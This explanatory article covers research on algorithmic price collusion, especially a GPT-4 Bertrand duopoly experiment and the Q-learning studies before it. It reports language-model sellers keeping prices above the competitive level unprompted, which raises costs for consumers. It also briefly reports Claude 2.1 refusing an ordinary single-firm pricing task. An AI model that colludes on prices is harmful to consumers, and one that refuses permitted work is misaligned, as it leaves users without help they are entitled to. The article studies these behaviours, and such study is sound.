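# Prices above the competitive level set by language-model sellers in repeated Bertrand experiments

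## Price competition between two sellers, and what simpler algorithms did in it

Many firms now let software set their prices. Economists and competition authorities have worried for some years that rival firms' pricing programs could charge more than the competitive price, even though nobody told them to and they exchange no messages. Since late 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for this behaviour. In these experiments, two competing firms each use a program that asks a language model for a price, and they sell against each other in a simulated market for hundreds of rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the best-known of these experiments with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and their sellers' prices settled well above the competitive level.

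How far prices are above the competitive level can be calculated exactly only because the market is artificial. Fish and colleagues took their market from earlier work on much simpler learning programs, whose results are also the natural comparison for their own.

### The market

In a differentiated Bertrand duopoly, two firms sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of bottled water. In each period, the firms set their prices simultaneously, and customers then compare the prices and buy one brand, the other, or nothing. In Joseph Bertrand's original model, the products are identical, so a firm that is cheaper by even a cent takes every customer, and the two firms drive the price down to cost. When the products differ, a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers, so both firms keep a margin even when they compete hard.

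The version that most of this research uses gives demand a "logit" form, which comes from statistical models of how people choose among options. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose the parameter values, and their set-up has since become what Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call the standard benchmark environment of the field. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

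q₁ = 100 · e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

units and earns a profit of

π₁ = (p₁ − c) · q₁.

Here a is the quality of each product, set at 2, and c is the cost of making one unit, set at 1. a₀ measures how attractive it is to buy nothing (the "outside option"). It is set at 0, which makes the last term in the denominator equal to 1. μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the two products seem to customers. As μ shrinks toward zero, a given price gap moves more customers, and the market approaches Bertrand's original case. The factor of 100 only sets the scale and can be read as 100 potential customers per period. Fish and colleagues added it because they thought "80.4 units sold" would be more natural for a language model than "0.804".

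### The competitive price and the monopoly price

A firm that cares only about its profit in the current period raises its price until the extra earned on each sale no longer makes up for the customers it loses. In the logit market this happens when the margin p − c equals μ/(1 − s), where s is the firm's share of the 100 customers. If both firms satisfy that condition, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and the market is in a Nash equilibrium. There is exactly one equilibrium price in this market, called the Bertrand–Nash price, and it is the competitive benchmark throughout the literature.

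A single owner of both firms would price differently, because it would lose profit only when a customer bought nothing, not when one switched between its brands. The condition becomes p − c = μ/s₀, where s₀ is the share of customers who buy nothing, and the price that solves it is the joint-monopoly price.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives the two prices as about 1.473 and 1.925. The quantities and profits below are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from any of the papers.

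| Prices | Units the firm sells | The firm's profit | The rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (Bertrand–Nash) | 47.1 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.925 (joint monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| The firm cuts to 1.66, the rival stays at 1.925 | 62.4 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 50% more than under competition. Customers who still buy pay more, and the number who buy nothing rises from about 6 in 100 to 27 in 100.

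As the last row shows, if the rival charges 1.925, a firm earns the most in that period, 41.2, by cutting its price to about 1.66. The rival's best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55, the best reply to that is about 1.51, then 1.49, and the prices approach the competitive level of 1.473. Two firms that always choose the best reply to the last price they saw, without looking further ahead, therefore end at the competitive price wherever they start.

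### Measuring the distance: the profit gain Δ

Researchers want one number for where a pair of sellers ended up between these benchmarks. Calvano and colleagues define the average profit gain as

Δ = (observed profit per firm − Bertrand–Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Bertrand–Nash profit),

so that 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the outcome a monopolist would choose. With the numbers above the denominator is 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46.

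Δ is easy to misread because it rises faster than price at first as prices move from the Bertrand–Nash level toward the monopoly level. If both firms charge 1.70, almost exactly halfway between the two benchmark prices, each earns 30.4 and Δ is already about 0.71. Profit changes very little near the monopoly price, so most of the gain comes at lower prices. Δ falls again if both firms price above the monopoly level. At 2.10 it is about 0.80, although customers are worse off than at 1.925. Some papers instead use a price index, with 0 at the Bertrand–Nash price and 1 at the joint-monopoly price, which gives quite different values for the same market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a price index of 0.67 for their simulated sellers, which corresponds to a Δ of roughly 0.86 if both firms charge the same steady price.

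### Why repeated play changes the answer

A firm that meets its rival only once gains by cutting its price from 1.925 to 1.66. If the two will meet again, the firm must also consider what the rival will charge next time. Textbooks usually assume that both firms follow a rule called a grim trigger, charging 1.925 as long as both have always done so and 1.473 forever after any price cut. The threat is believable because 1.473 is each firm's best price when the other charges 1.473.

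How much the threat weighs depends on the discount factor δ, the value a firm puts today on one unit of profit next period. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 33.75 in every period, worth 33.75/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cuts earns 41.17 once and 22.29 ever after, worth 41.17 + δ · 22.29/(1 − δ). The cut does not pay when

δ ≥ (41.17 − 33.75) / (41.17 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39.

This figure is also calculated from the formulas, and it agrees with the threshold of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues mention for the same market. Their simulated sellers have a discount factor of 0.95, well above that threshold. At 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 675, compared with about 465 for cutting it.

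Punishment for a price cut need not last forever. If both firms charge 1.473 for one period after a cut and then return to 1.925, the firm that cut its price gains 7.42 in the period of the cut and loses 11.46 in the next, so the cut is unprofitable for any discount factor above about 0.65. A brief price war is enough to deter price cuts if the firms are patient, each can see what the other charged, and there is no known last period after which punishment would be impossible.

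The calculation shows only that sellers can sustain high prices. Charging 1.473 in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many patterns in between. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium a given pair of sellers will reach, or explain how two sellers who cannot talk would reach one with high prices, so people run experiments to find out.

### What counts as collusion

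Some disputes about results in this area are disputes about words. "Supra-competitive" describes any price or profit above the Bertrand–Nash level, whatever the cause. "Tacit collusion" means that firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the other to respond to a price cut with low prices of its own. Calvano and colleagues insist on this distinction, following Joseph Harrington, who holds that collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme that gives firms a reason to keep prices up. Without such a scheme, high prices may arise simply because sellers have failed to notice that a price cut would be profitable.

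In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learning programs which set quantities instead of prices restricted output, as a cartel would. But the programs restricted it even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Threats can't work under those conditions, so the programs were hardly colluding in Harrington's sense.

"Algorithmic collusion" is the broadest of these terms. In 2024, Ibrahim Abada, Joseph Harrington, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn thought it was too early for a precise definition, and proposed using the term whenever learning algorithms produce supra-competitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. Fish and colleagues use it this way, as does *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), though that paper grants that high algorithmic prices are different from collusion proper. Under the broad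 definition, an experimenter only has to record high prices and show that nobody asked for them. A claim of tacit collusion also requires evidence about what happens, or what the sellers expect to happen, after one of them cuts its price.

### Q-learning sellers

The sellers of Calvano and colleagues use Q-learning, a method from the late 1980s by which a program learns from trial and error. Each seller may choose among 15 prices, from 1.43 (just below Bertrand–Nash) to 1.97 (just above joint monopoly). It remembers the two prices of the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price it could charge there, it keeps a running estimate of the profit that would follow, present and future together. That makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After each period it corrects one of them:

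new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit just earned + δ · best estimate in the new situation),

where α, the learning rate, is 0.15 in the experiment that the paper examines most closely. Usually the seller charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random, in order to learn about options it would otherwise never try, and the probability of doing so starts at 1 and fades toward zero. The seller knows nothing of the demand formula and has no instruction about its rival beyond the fact that the rival's last price forms part of the situation.

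Calvano and colleagues ran this market 1,000 times for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random choice fades. They stopped a run when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs met this condition, but it took about 400,000 periods at the fastest settings, about 850,000 in the middle of the range, and several million at the most exploratory settings.

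The sellers ended up far from the competitive outcome. The average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings, and 0.85 in the closely examined experiment. Prices were almost always above the Bertrand–Nash level and rarely as high as the joint-monopoly level. In about 64 percent of the runs each seller settled on a constant price, and in the others prices cycled, most often over two periods. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, but stayed well above zero.

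Two checks suggest that poor learning alone did not cause the high prices. When Calvano and colleagues made the sellers short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35, Δ dropped to 0.16. Δ was also small when they removed the memory of past prices, so that no seller could respond to a price cut. The coarse price list alone could account for a Δ of about 0.12, so these sellers were pricing more or less competitively. However, Δ rose again as δ fell below 0.35, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

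Whether prices end up high depends on the learning algorithm as well as the market. Nisan and Zerah tested two other standard learning methods, Multiplicative Weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader, in the same kind of duopoly, and both reached the competitive price. They then proved a more general result. If each seller learns to stop using any price that has almost always earned less than some other particular price would have, then in the long run both sellers spend nearly all their time within two steps of the Bertrand–Nash price on the price list. The proof resembles the chain of best replies above. Very high prices earn less than lower ones whatever the rival does, so the sellers stop using them. The next highest prices then earn less too, and so on down the list. Very low prices are eliminated in the same way, starting from the bottom.

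The theorem does not apply to Q-learning because its estimates include future profits. A price cut that earns more today can still get a low estimate if it leads to both sellers charging low prices later. If Nisan and Zerah are right about this cause, a cut should lead to a period of low prices, and Calvano and colleagues had built a test for that.

### The forced price cut

After a pair of sellers had settled on their strategies, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept using the strategy it had learned, and the other seller returned to its own in the next period. Calvano and colleagues then recorded both prices.

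When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its price too. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival went down by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Both sellers then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases they were back at the old price after five to seven periods. The seller that cut first lost about 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The sellers never used a grim trigger, in which a single cut is punished with permanently low prices. Calvano and colleagues think this is because sellers that experiment at random will eventually undercut each other by accident, and a pair using a grim trigger would then be stuck at low prices.

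They took this pattern as evidence of real tacit collusion, and for several years the graph of prices dropping and then returning was the strongest evidence in the field. They also anticipated the objection that the two learned tables might return prices to a resting point after any disturbance, without punishing the cut. They replied that after small forced cuts, both sellers went below the price of the cut before recovering, which a system that only returns to a resting point should not do.

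Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. Then they forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price much as before, from 1.78 to about 1.51, a response Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. This finding weakens the argument from small cuts, because prices also fell after a move that no cartel would want to discourage. It does not rule out punishment, because a rule of responding to every departure with low prices can still be part of an equilibrium.

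Their other finding is more damaging to the original study. With learning switched off, they computed each seller's most profitable strategy against its partner's fixed strategy, with no limit on how often or how deeply it could cut its price. That strategy earned 17.5 percent more on average than the seller's actual one. Cutting the price for one period and then returning to the old strategy was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, much as in the original study, but a better-planned deviation was usually profitable. On this account, prices stay high because neither seller ever tries the profitable deviation once random experimentation has died away.

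Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium, with average losses of only 0.2 percent from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile the figures by interpreting that test as measuring single-step improvements, after which the seller returns to its own strategy. Differences in training also explain part of the gap. Most of their pairs learned for a fixed two million periods, and in five pairs trained by the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gain is substantial. The high prices look solid, since both teams find them. The claim that a threat sustains them is less well supported, and seeing prices fall and then recover after a forced cut is not enough to settle it.

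### Why language models came next

Even people who accepted the 2020 result doubted that it mattered for real firms, most obviously because the programs took so long to learn. If a period lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods of learning take about eight years, and for much of that time the seller charges real customers random prices. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this, but answered that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete and that firms could train their programs in simulation first.

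Training Q-learning sellers in simulation helps less than one might hope, because they mostly learn to coordinate on high prices with a particular partner. When trained sellers were matched with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered only as the new pairs learned again, which took less than a tenth of the original time. Sellers do not recover with learning switched off, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the price index drop from 0.67 to 0.13 when such sellers faced partners they had not trained with.

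Exploitation by a smarter competitor was another worry. Calvano and colleagues saw very little scope for it once learning was over, but left open what a rival could do during the learning phase, and given the 17.5 percent figure, there may be scope afterwards as well. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the simulations, which assume that both firms commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule one might try does better. Firms would probably need a cartel agreement to synchronise their software so closely. The paper concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals, and that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms that nobody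 built to collude.

These objections concern Q-learning and similar algorithms, and they apply poorly to a language model, which has been trained on a large body of text before it sets its first price. A firm can therefore use one without a long and costly learning phase, and the model handles many unfamiliar situations tolerably well. Fish and colleagues give this as their reason for testing language models in the same market, where their GPT-4 sellers had 300 periods instead of several hundred thousand.

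## How the GPT-4 pricing experiment was built

A few months before Fish and colleagues collected their data, Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had already used GPT-4 to set prices for both firms in a Bertrand duopoly. They wanted a cheap substitute for human subjects in economic experiments.

### The earlier duopoly

The market of Han and colleagues has straight-line demand instead of the logit form. Firm 1 sells

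q₁ = 1400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

units, firm 2's demand is the mirror image, and each unit costs 2 to make. The Bertrand–Nash price is 6 and the joint-monopoly price is 8. In every round, each firm's model (GPT-4 version 0314) received the firm's own prices, sales and profits for the last 20 rounds, along with the rival's prices. Every 20 rounds it also received averages going back as far as 400 rounds and its own earlier strategy notes. It then wrote a new strategy, which it read before each of the next 20 decisions.

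Both firms started at a price of 2, equal to cost. They tried prices across the whole range between 6 and 8, undercut each other a few times, and settled at about 7 after more than 300 rounds. By the demand formula, each firm earns 3,200 when both charge 6, 3,500 at 7 and 3,600 at 8, so Δ is 0.75 and profits are closer to the monopoly level than prices are. The firms could not communicate in this setup; when they could exchange messages, prices rose to nearly 8.

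The evidence is thin, though, because Han and colleagues list only two runs with these exact settings, plus two that began from other prices. Their prompt may also have contributed to the result. It described a two-player game that was "not a zero-sum game", and gave the goal as "not beating the other player" but earning the most profit. It also encouraged each firm to explore its prices actively. In a run without that encouragement, the firms rarely tried new prices and had barely begun to converge after 400 rounds. In another, with instructions to price aggressively, they alternated between high prices and price wars for 2,000 rounds. One sentence in the instructions apparently made a large difference, but it is hard to be sure with only one run of each kind.

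Other researchers have since used the method. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* (2026) announced simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann in which language-model firms in a Bertrand duopoly also kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

Fish and colleagues wanted to know how language models would set prices if real firms asked them to, so their prompt presents a user who sells a product and wants help pricing it. The prompt never mentions a game or a player.

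### One period, from prompt to profit

A run lasts 300 periods. In each period, each of the two sellers sends one request to GPT-4 and gets one price back. The model is version 0613, which is distinct from the later GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. It keeps no memory from one request to the next, so whatever a seller has learned about its market must be in the text of the prompt. That text has five parts:

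1. an opening instruction, which sets the goal of long-run profit and is the only part that changes between P1 and P2;
2. the cost of making one unit, and a price above which no customer would buy;
3. the contents of two text files, PLANS.txt and INSIGHTS.txt, exactly as the seller wrote them one period earlier;
4. a record of the last 100 periods, with the seller's own price, quantity sold and profit, and the competitor's price;
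5. a form for the model to fill in.

The form has four fields: observations and thoughts, new content for PLANS.txt, new content for INSIGHTS.txt, and the chosen price. The price comes last so that the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses a price. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, tends to improve a model's answers to complicated questions. The program then discards the observations and replaces the two old files with the new ones. Any remark the model doesn't copy into the new files is lost, and the prompt includes a warning about this. From period 102 onward, only the files can preserve information from the earliest periods.

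The price field in the form has the instruction "just the number, nothing else." Language models often answer in full sentences anyway, so the program searches the answer for the price. If the model does not follow the form, the program repeats the request, and it stops the run after ten failures in a row. No duopoly run ended this way. Usable answers were harder to get at first. In a 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues showed examples from early trials in which GPT-4 had to issue typed commands. It once set the price to the letter C, and once added a made-up error message to its notes.

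After both sellers set their prices, the program uses the logit demand formula to calculate each seller's sales and profit. The program then shows each seller both prices, but only its own sales and profit.

Fish and colleagues print one full prompt from period 10, given to a seller whose opening instruction differs slightly from both P1 and P2. In period 4 this seller had charged 1.75 while its rival charged 2.50, and it sold 70.54 units for a profit of 52.90. By period 9 both firms charged 1.80, and the seller sold 40.83 units for a profit of 32.66. It had written in its insights file that a price slightly below the competitor's earns the most, and had cautioned against very low prices. Its plan was to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival.

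That plan is hard to carry out when both firms set prices at the same time. In period 8, the seller went 5 cents below the rival's last price, but the rival cut its price to exactly the same level. In period 9, both firms cut their prices by another 5 cents.

Fish and colleagues left GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, at the default of 1. Two sellers with identical instructions can therefore charge different prices from the first period onward, and repeated runs of the same market take different courses.

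### What the prompt leaves out

The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or the two benchmark prices, so a seller has to work out from its own sales how customers respond to price.

The prompt mentions a competitor but gives no hint of who or what sets the competitor's price, so a seller cannot know that its rival is a program, let alone one that uses the same model. The prompt also doesn't mention responding to price cuts, avoiding price wars or cooperating with the other firm. If a seller writes about those subjects in its plans, the idea came from the model or from the price record.

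The prompt also does not give the number of periods, so the sellers know of no last period that would undermine the threat of punishment. Unlike the Q-learning sellers, they have no discount factor. The only guidance about time is the phrase "in the long run", and nobody can say what discount factor that corresponds to.

Fish and colleagues also used requests that were exempt from OpenAI's model training, so information could not pass from one seller to another through an updated model. Both sellers still use the same model, so they share the same tendencies. The Q-learning simulations were criticized for giving both firms the same algorithm, but that assumption may be more realistic here, since many firms buy their language models from the same few companies.

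### The two instructions

Every seller's prompt opens with the same three sentences, which Fish and colleagues label P0. They describe the user who needs a price, introduce the data and files, and make it the "TOP PRIORITY" to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". The prompts P1 and P2 both begin with P0, then ask the seller to "explore many different pricing strategies", and differ only in the text after that request.

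The P1 prompt instructs the seller to explore while "keeping in mind your primary goal of maximizing profit" and says it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". This wording mostly repeats the goal and adds no information about the market.

P2 invites the seller to include "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and reminds it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also instructs the seller to settle on a strategy only "once you are confident it yields the most profits possible".

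P1 and P2 are compared because a shopkeeper might write either one without intending to collude. The comparison can show that wording matters, but not which words are responsible, because P2 differs from P1 in several ways. P2 permits risk, mentions undercutting, sets a condition for ending the search, and lacks P1's warning. That warning could itself discourage price cuts if the model treats a cut as undermining profitability.

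Any difference in prices might arise because P2 tells sellers that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more product sold, and P1 does not. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had shown in 2023 that Q-learning sellers can behave quite differently once they have the information that lower prices sell more. Fish and colleagues tested this explanation in September 2025. They gave new sellers the P1 or P2 prompt with an empty history and empty files, and instead of requesting a price, they asked whether pricing below the competitor would typically lead to more product sold. The sellers answered yes in 20 of 20 samples with each prompt, so P1 sellers evidently have this information too. However, a model can answer a direct question correctly and still give the point little weight when it sets a price, so P2 may work by making the fact more prominent.

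In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment with 21 duopolies in which both firms had P1 and 21 in which both had P2. The firms made 25,200 pricing decisions in total. Fish and colleagues varied only the opening of the prompt, partly because earlier research had found that the beginning of a prompt influences a model's behaviour the most.

### The price ceiling, the currency and the rounding

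Of the smaller design choices that could have pushed prices up or down, the most likely is the prompt's statement of the most a customer would pay. With a unit cost of $1, the prompt contains the line "No customer would pay more than $4.51," a ceiling 2.34 times the joint-monopoly price. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues describe the multiple as a random draw between 1.5 and 2.5, but the two ceilings that appear in the sellers' published plans, $4.51 at a cost of $1 and $14.44 at a cost of $3.20, are both 2.34 times the joint-monopoly price.

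The line is there to keep the model from trying absurdly high prices, and commercial pricing software often has a similar upper limit. It is also practically true, because under the demand formula a firm that charges 4.51 sells less than a hundredth of a unit per period even if its rival sells nothing. The ceiling therefore doesn't rule out any price a seller would have good reason to charge.

The price ceiling might still act as an anchor. Before the first sale, a seller knows only the cost of 1 and the ceiling of 4.51, and both benchmark prices are in the lower third of that range. In the two example prompts that Fish and colleagues print, the rival opened at 2.76 and at 3.75, far above the joint-monopoly price of 1.92. The firms in Han, Wu and Xiao's experiment started at cost and had to raise their prices from there. Sellers quickly correct an opening price like 3.75, since the firm that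 chose it sold about 0.01 units while its competitor sold 88. But prices can then approach their final level from above, as each seller finds out how far it has to come down. The ceiling also remained visible to sellers throughout, and one P1 seller's plans still included a reminder of the $4.51 cap in period 278.

Fish and colleagues varied the currency unit because a language model may respond differently to $2 and $20, even though multiplying every price and cost in the market by the same factor changes nothing for an economist or a Q-learning program. They ran each experiment at three scales, multiplying all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, with seven runs per scale for each of P1 and P2. They then divided the results by the same factor to make them comparable.

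| Scale | Unit cost | Bertrand–Nash price | Joint-monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| 3.2 | $3.20 | $4.71 | $6.16 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $14.73 | $19.25 |

The middle scale, 3.2, makes it possible to detect whether the model simply favours round prices. A model with that preference might settle on $2 at a scale of 1 and $20 at a scale of 10, which are the same price after rescaling, slightly above the monopoly price. At 3.2, the nearest round prices are $5, close to the competitive price, and $6, close to the monopoly price, so the preference would show up as a difference between the scales.

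Rounding is the least worrying of the three. All amounts in the market record have two decimals, so the sellers effectively price in whole cents. This is much finer than the list of 15 prices used by the Q-learning sellers. There are about 45 one-cent steps between the two benchmarks at the smallest scale and about 450 at the largest. Two decimals are also enough for a seller to see in its record that undercutting is profitable in the short run. When both firms charge 1.80, a seller that cuts its price to 1.79 earns 33.02 instead of 32.66.

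### Choosing the model

High prices in a duopoly could simply mean that the model is bad at setting prices. Fish and colleagues therefore began with a market that had only one firm, where the best price can be calculated and there is nobody to collude with. Under the demand formula, that price is about 1.80 when the firm's cost is 1. It is below the joint-monopoly price because the firm has no second product for departing customers to buy.

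The researchers ran each of five models three times with the P0 instruction, once at each currency scale, for 300 periods per run. A run counted as converged if, after dropping the highest and lowest tenth of prices from the last 100 periods, the rest stayed within 5 percent of some level. The test allows a fairly wide range of prices but only a small loss of profit, since a firm that misses the best price by 5 percent still earns about 98 percent of the maximum.

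| Model | Usable answers | Price converged | Converged to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Instant | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4 set prices close to the most profitable one within 100 periods. It earned at least 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of the remaining periods.

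The other models failed in different ways. Claude Instant settled on a steady but wrong price in every run. Llama 2 could not fill in the form. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once in period 2 and once in period 6. In one refusal it objected to recommendations that "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers", although there was no competitor and the user had only asked for help with a price.

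Three runs per model is a small sample, but the gap between GPT-4 and the rest is wide enough to justify choosing GPT-4. That choice limits the main experiment to a single model already known to be able to find a profitable price. Newer models have long since replaced all five. Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 duopoly in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released two years after the original experiment.

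### Do the written files matter?

In 2024, Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans and insights files made any difference, given that the seller already sees 100 periods of prices and profits. They again used a single GPT-4 firm and ran the market 12 times in each of four versions. In the standard version, the seller read both files as usual. In the other three, the program blanked the plans, the insights or both before the next period. The model still wrote both files in every version, so it always had the same room to reason before setting a price.

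With both the plans and insights files, all 12 runs converged to the monopoly price. All 12 also converged with only the plans file, 11 of 12 with only the insights file, and 6 of 12 with neither. If the files made no difference, a gap as large as 12 against 6 would occur by chance about once in 70 tries.

A seller needs some written notes to price reliably, but either the plans file or the insights file is enough. This is plausible because the model can easily record a price range that worked in either one. Half the runs succeeded without any notes, so the price record alone provides much of the information.

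The test uses a market with only one seller, where the best price never changes and the seller only has to find it and keep charging it. The test justifies giving the sellers files, but it doesn't show whether the files help two competing sellers keep their prices high. Answering that requires examining what the sellers wrote in the files and how the price responds when someone changes the text.

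## What the sellers wrote about price wars, and whether it moved their prices

High prices are tacit collusion only if sellers expect their rivals to punish a price cut. Prices alone do not show whether sellers expect this, but the plans that the GPT-4 sellers wrote in every period might. Fish and colleagues used these plans to find out whether the sellers were trying to avoid price wars, and whether this concern was greater among P1 sellers, who charged more than P2 sellers.

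The sellers were not asked directly how they would respond to a price cut, because Manning, Zhu and Horton had found in 2024 that language models are unreliable at describing their own strategies. Turpin and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that a model's explanation of an answer may not match what produced it. A written plan to avoid a price war is therefore weak evidence until someone shows that such plans change the price.

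### Counting the sentences

The 42 duopoly runs produced 25,200 plans. Fish and colleagues split them into 88,419 sentences, counting each list item as one sentence, and 49 percent of these came from P1 runs. They found "price war" or "pricing war" in 239 sentences, about 1 in 370, so fewer than 1 plan in 100 contained either term.

P1 runs supplied 59.8 percent of the 239 sentences that mention a price war, so a P1 sentence was about one and a half times as likely as a P2 sentence to mention one. But sellers copy text from one plan to the next, so some of the 239 sentences are repeats. The printed samples include warnings against "deep price cuts that could spark price wars" in a P1 plan from period 23 and "significant price cuts that could initiate a price war" in one from period 24. These look like one seller's note, slightly reworded. With repeats like these, a few runs could account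 for much of the difference between the prompts.

A sentence can also mention a price war without any wish to avoid one. One P2 seller planned to hold its price at around $10 if a price war broke out, and to watch what the competitor did next. To sort the sentences by meaning, Fish and colleagues used an embedding model, a program that converts text into a list of numbers. Theirs, from OpenAI, gives 3,072 numbers for each sentence. These are the coordinates of a vector, an arrow in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions even if they share few words. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

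cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The classification compares each sentence's vector with two reference vectors, one for avoiding a price war and one for starting one. The avoidance reference is the average of the vectors of four sentences, including "Avoid a price war" and "A price war would be bad to bring about". The opposite reference is the average for four matching sentences in favour of price wars. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording. Of the 239 sentences, 221 (92 percent) were closer to the avoidance reference, and about 60 percent of those came from P1 runs.

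The method classified all 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of them were its reference sentences. The scores also suggest that it leans toward classifying sentences as avoidance. On a scale where positive means avoiding a price war and negative means starting one, the seven sentences against price wars averaged 0.13 and the seven in favour −0.06. A neutral sentence might well score slightly above zero and count as avoidance. The figure of 221 may therefore be somewhat high, though it seems very unlikely that many sellers were planning price wars.

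Sellers that write more about price wars do not always charge higher prices. In 2025 Fish and colleagues ran 12 duopolies with another prompt, P3, which gives P2 a new goal of maximising profits over many periods while always preferring profit received sooner. P3 plans were 1.8 times as likely as P2 plans to express concern about price wars, and at least as likely as P1 plans. Yet over the last 50 periods P3 sellers charged an average of 1.685, almost the same as P2 sellers, who charged 1.689. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model "think" about it more, and that this offset the effect of the new goal. That is possible, but the prices alone are equally consistent with neither the new goal nor the extra concern having any effect.

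### Changing the plan and asking again

A simulated market can be wound back to any period and run again with one thing changed. Fish and colleagues used this to test whether the written plans affect prices, and they call the method implantation. It works as follows:

1. Take a completed run, pick one of its two sellers, and go back to the moment before that seller sets its price in one of periods 2 to 13.
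2. Keep the opening instruction, the cost, the price ceiling and the market record exactly as they were.
3. Replace everything in the plans file with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and erase the insights file so that it can't contradict the new plan.
4. Send the prompt to GPT-4 and record the price it returns.
5. Compare that price with the one the same seller charged in the same period of the original run.

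They took three sentences from P1 plans. These were the sentences closest to the avoidance reference that also made sense on their own. One begins "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and another advises against "constantly undercutting the competitor prices". Multiplying three sentences by 42 runs, two sellers and 12 periods gives 3,024 new prices.

Han, Huffman and Liu surveyed human managers and found that those with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with low cognitive skills favoured undercutting. The managers with lower scores also charged less in practice. But the survey can't show whether the preference for undercutting caused the low prices, because cognitive skill might affect prices directly. With a language-model seller, a researcher can change the written plan and leave everything else about the seller the same,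 which nobody can do with a person.

With the price-war sentences in place, prices rose by 0.039 on average, by 0.058 in P2 runs and 0.020 in P1 runs. The average increase is 4.2 percent of a monopolist's markup in this market (1.925 − 1 = 0.925), a figure Fish and colleagues round to "approximately 5%". According to their test, an average difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. However, the 3,024 prices come from only 84 sellers, so they carry less information than 3,024 independent prices would.

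### What the rest of the plans contained

Since so few sentences mention price wars, Fish and colleagues also looked for patterns in all 88,419 sentences. They compressed each sentence's vector from 3,072 numbers to 20, which kept half of the variation between sentences. Then they sorted the vectors into 20 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of 20 centres and then moves the centres, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. A newer model, GPT-4o, wrote a four-word label for each cluster from the ten sentences nearest its centre. Each cluster contains between 2.5 and 9.1 percent of all sentences.

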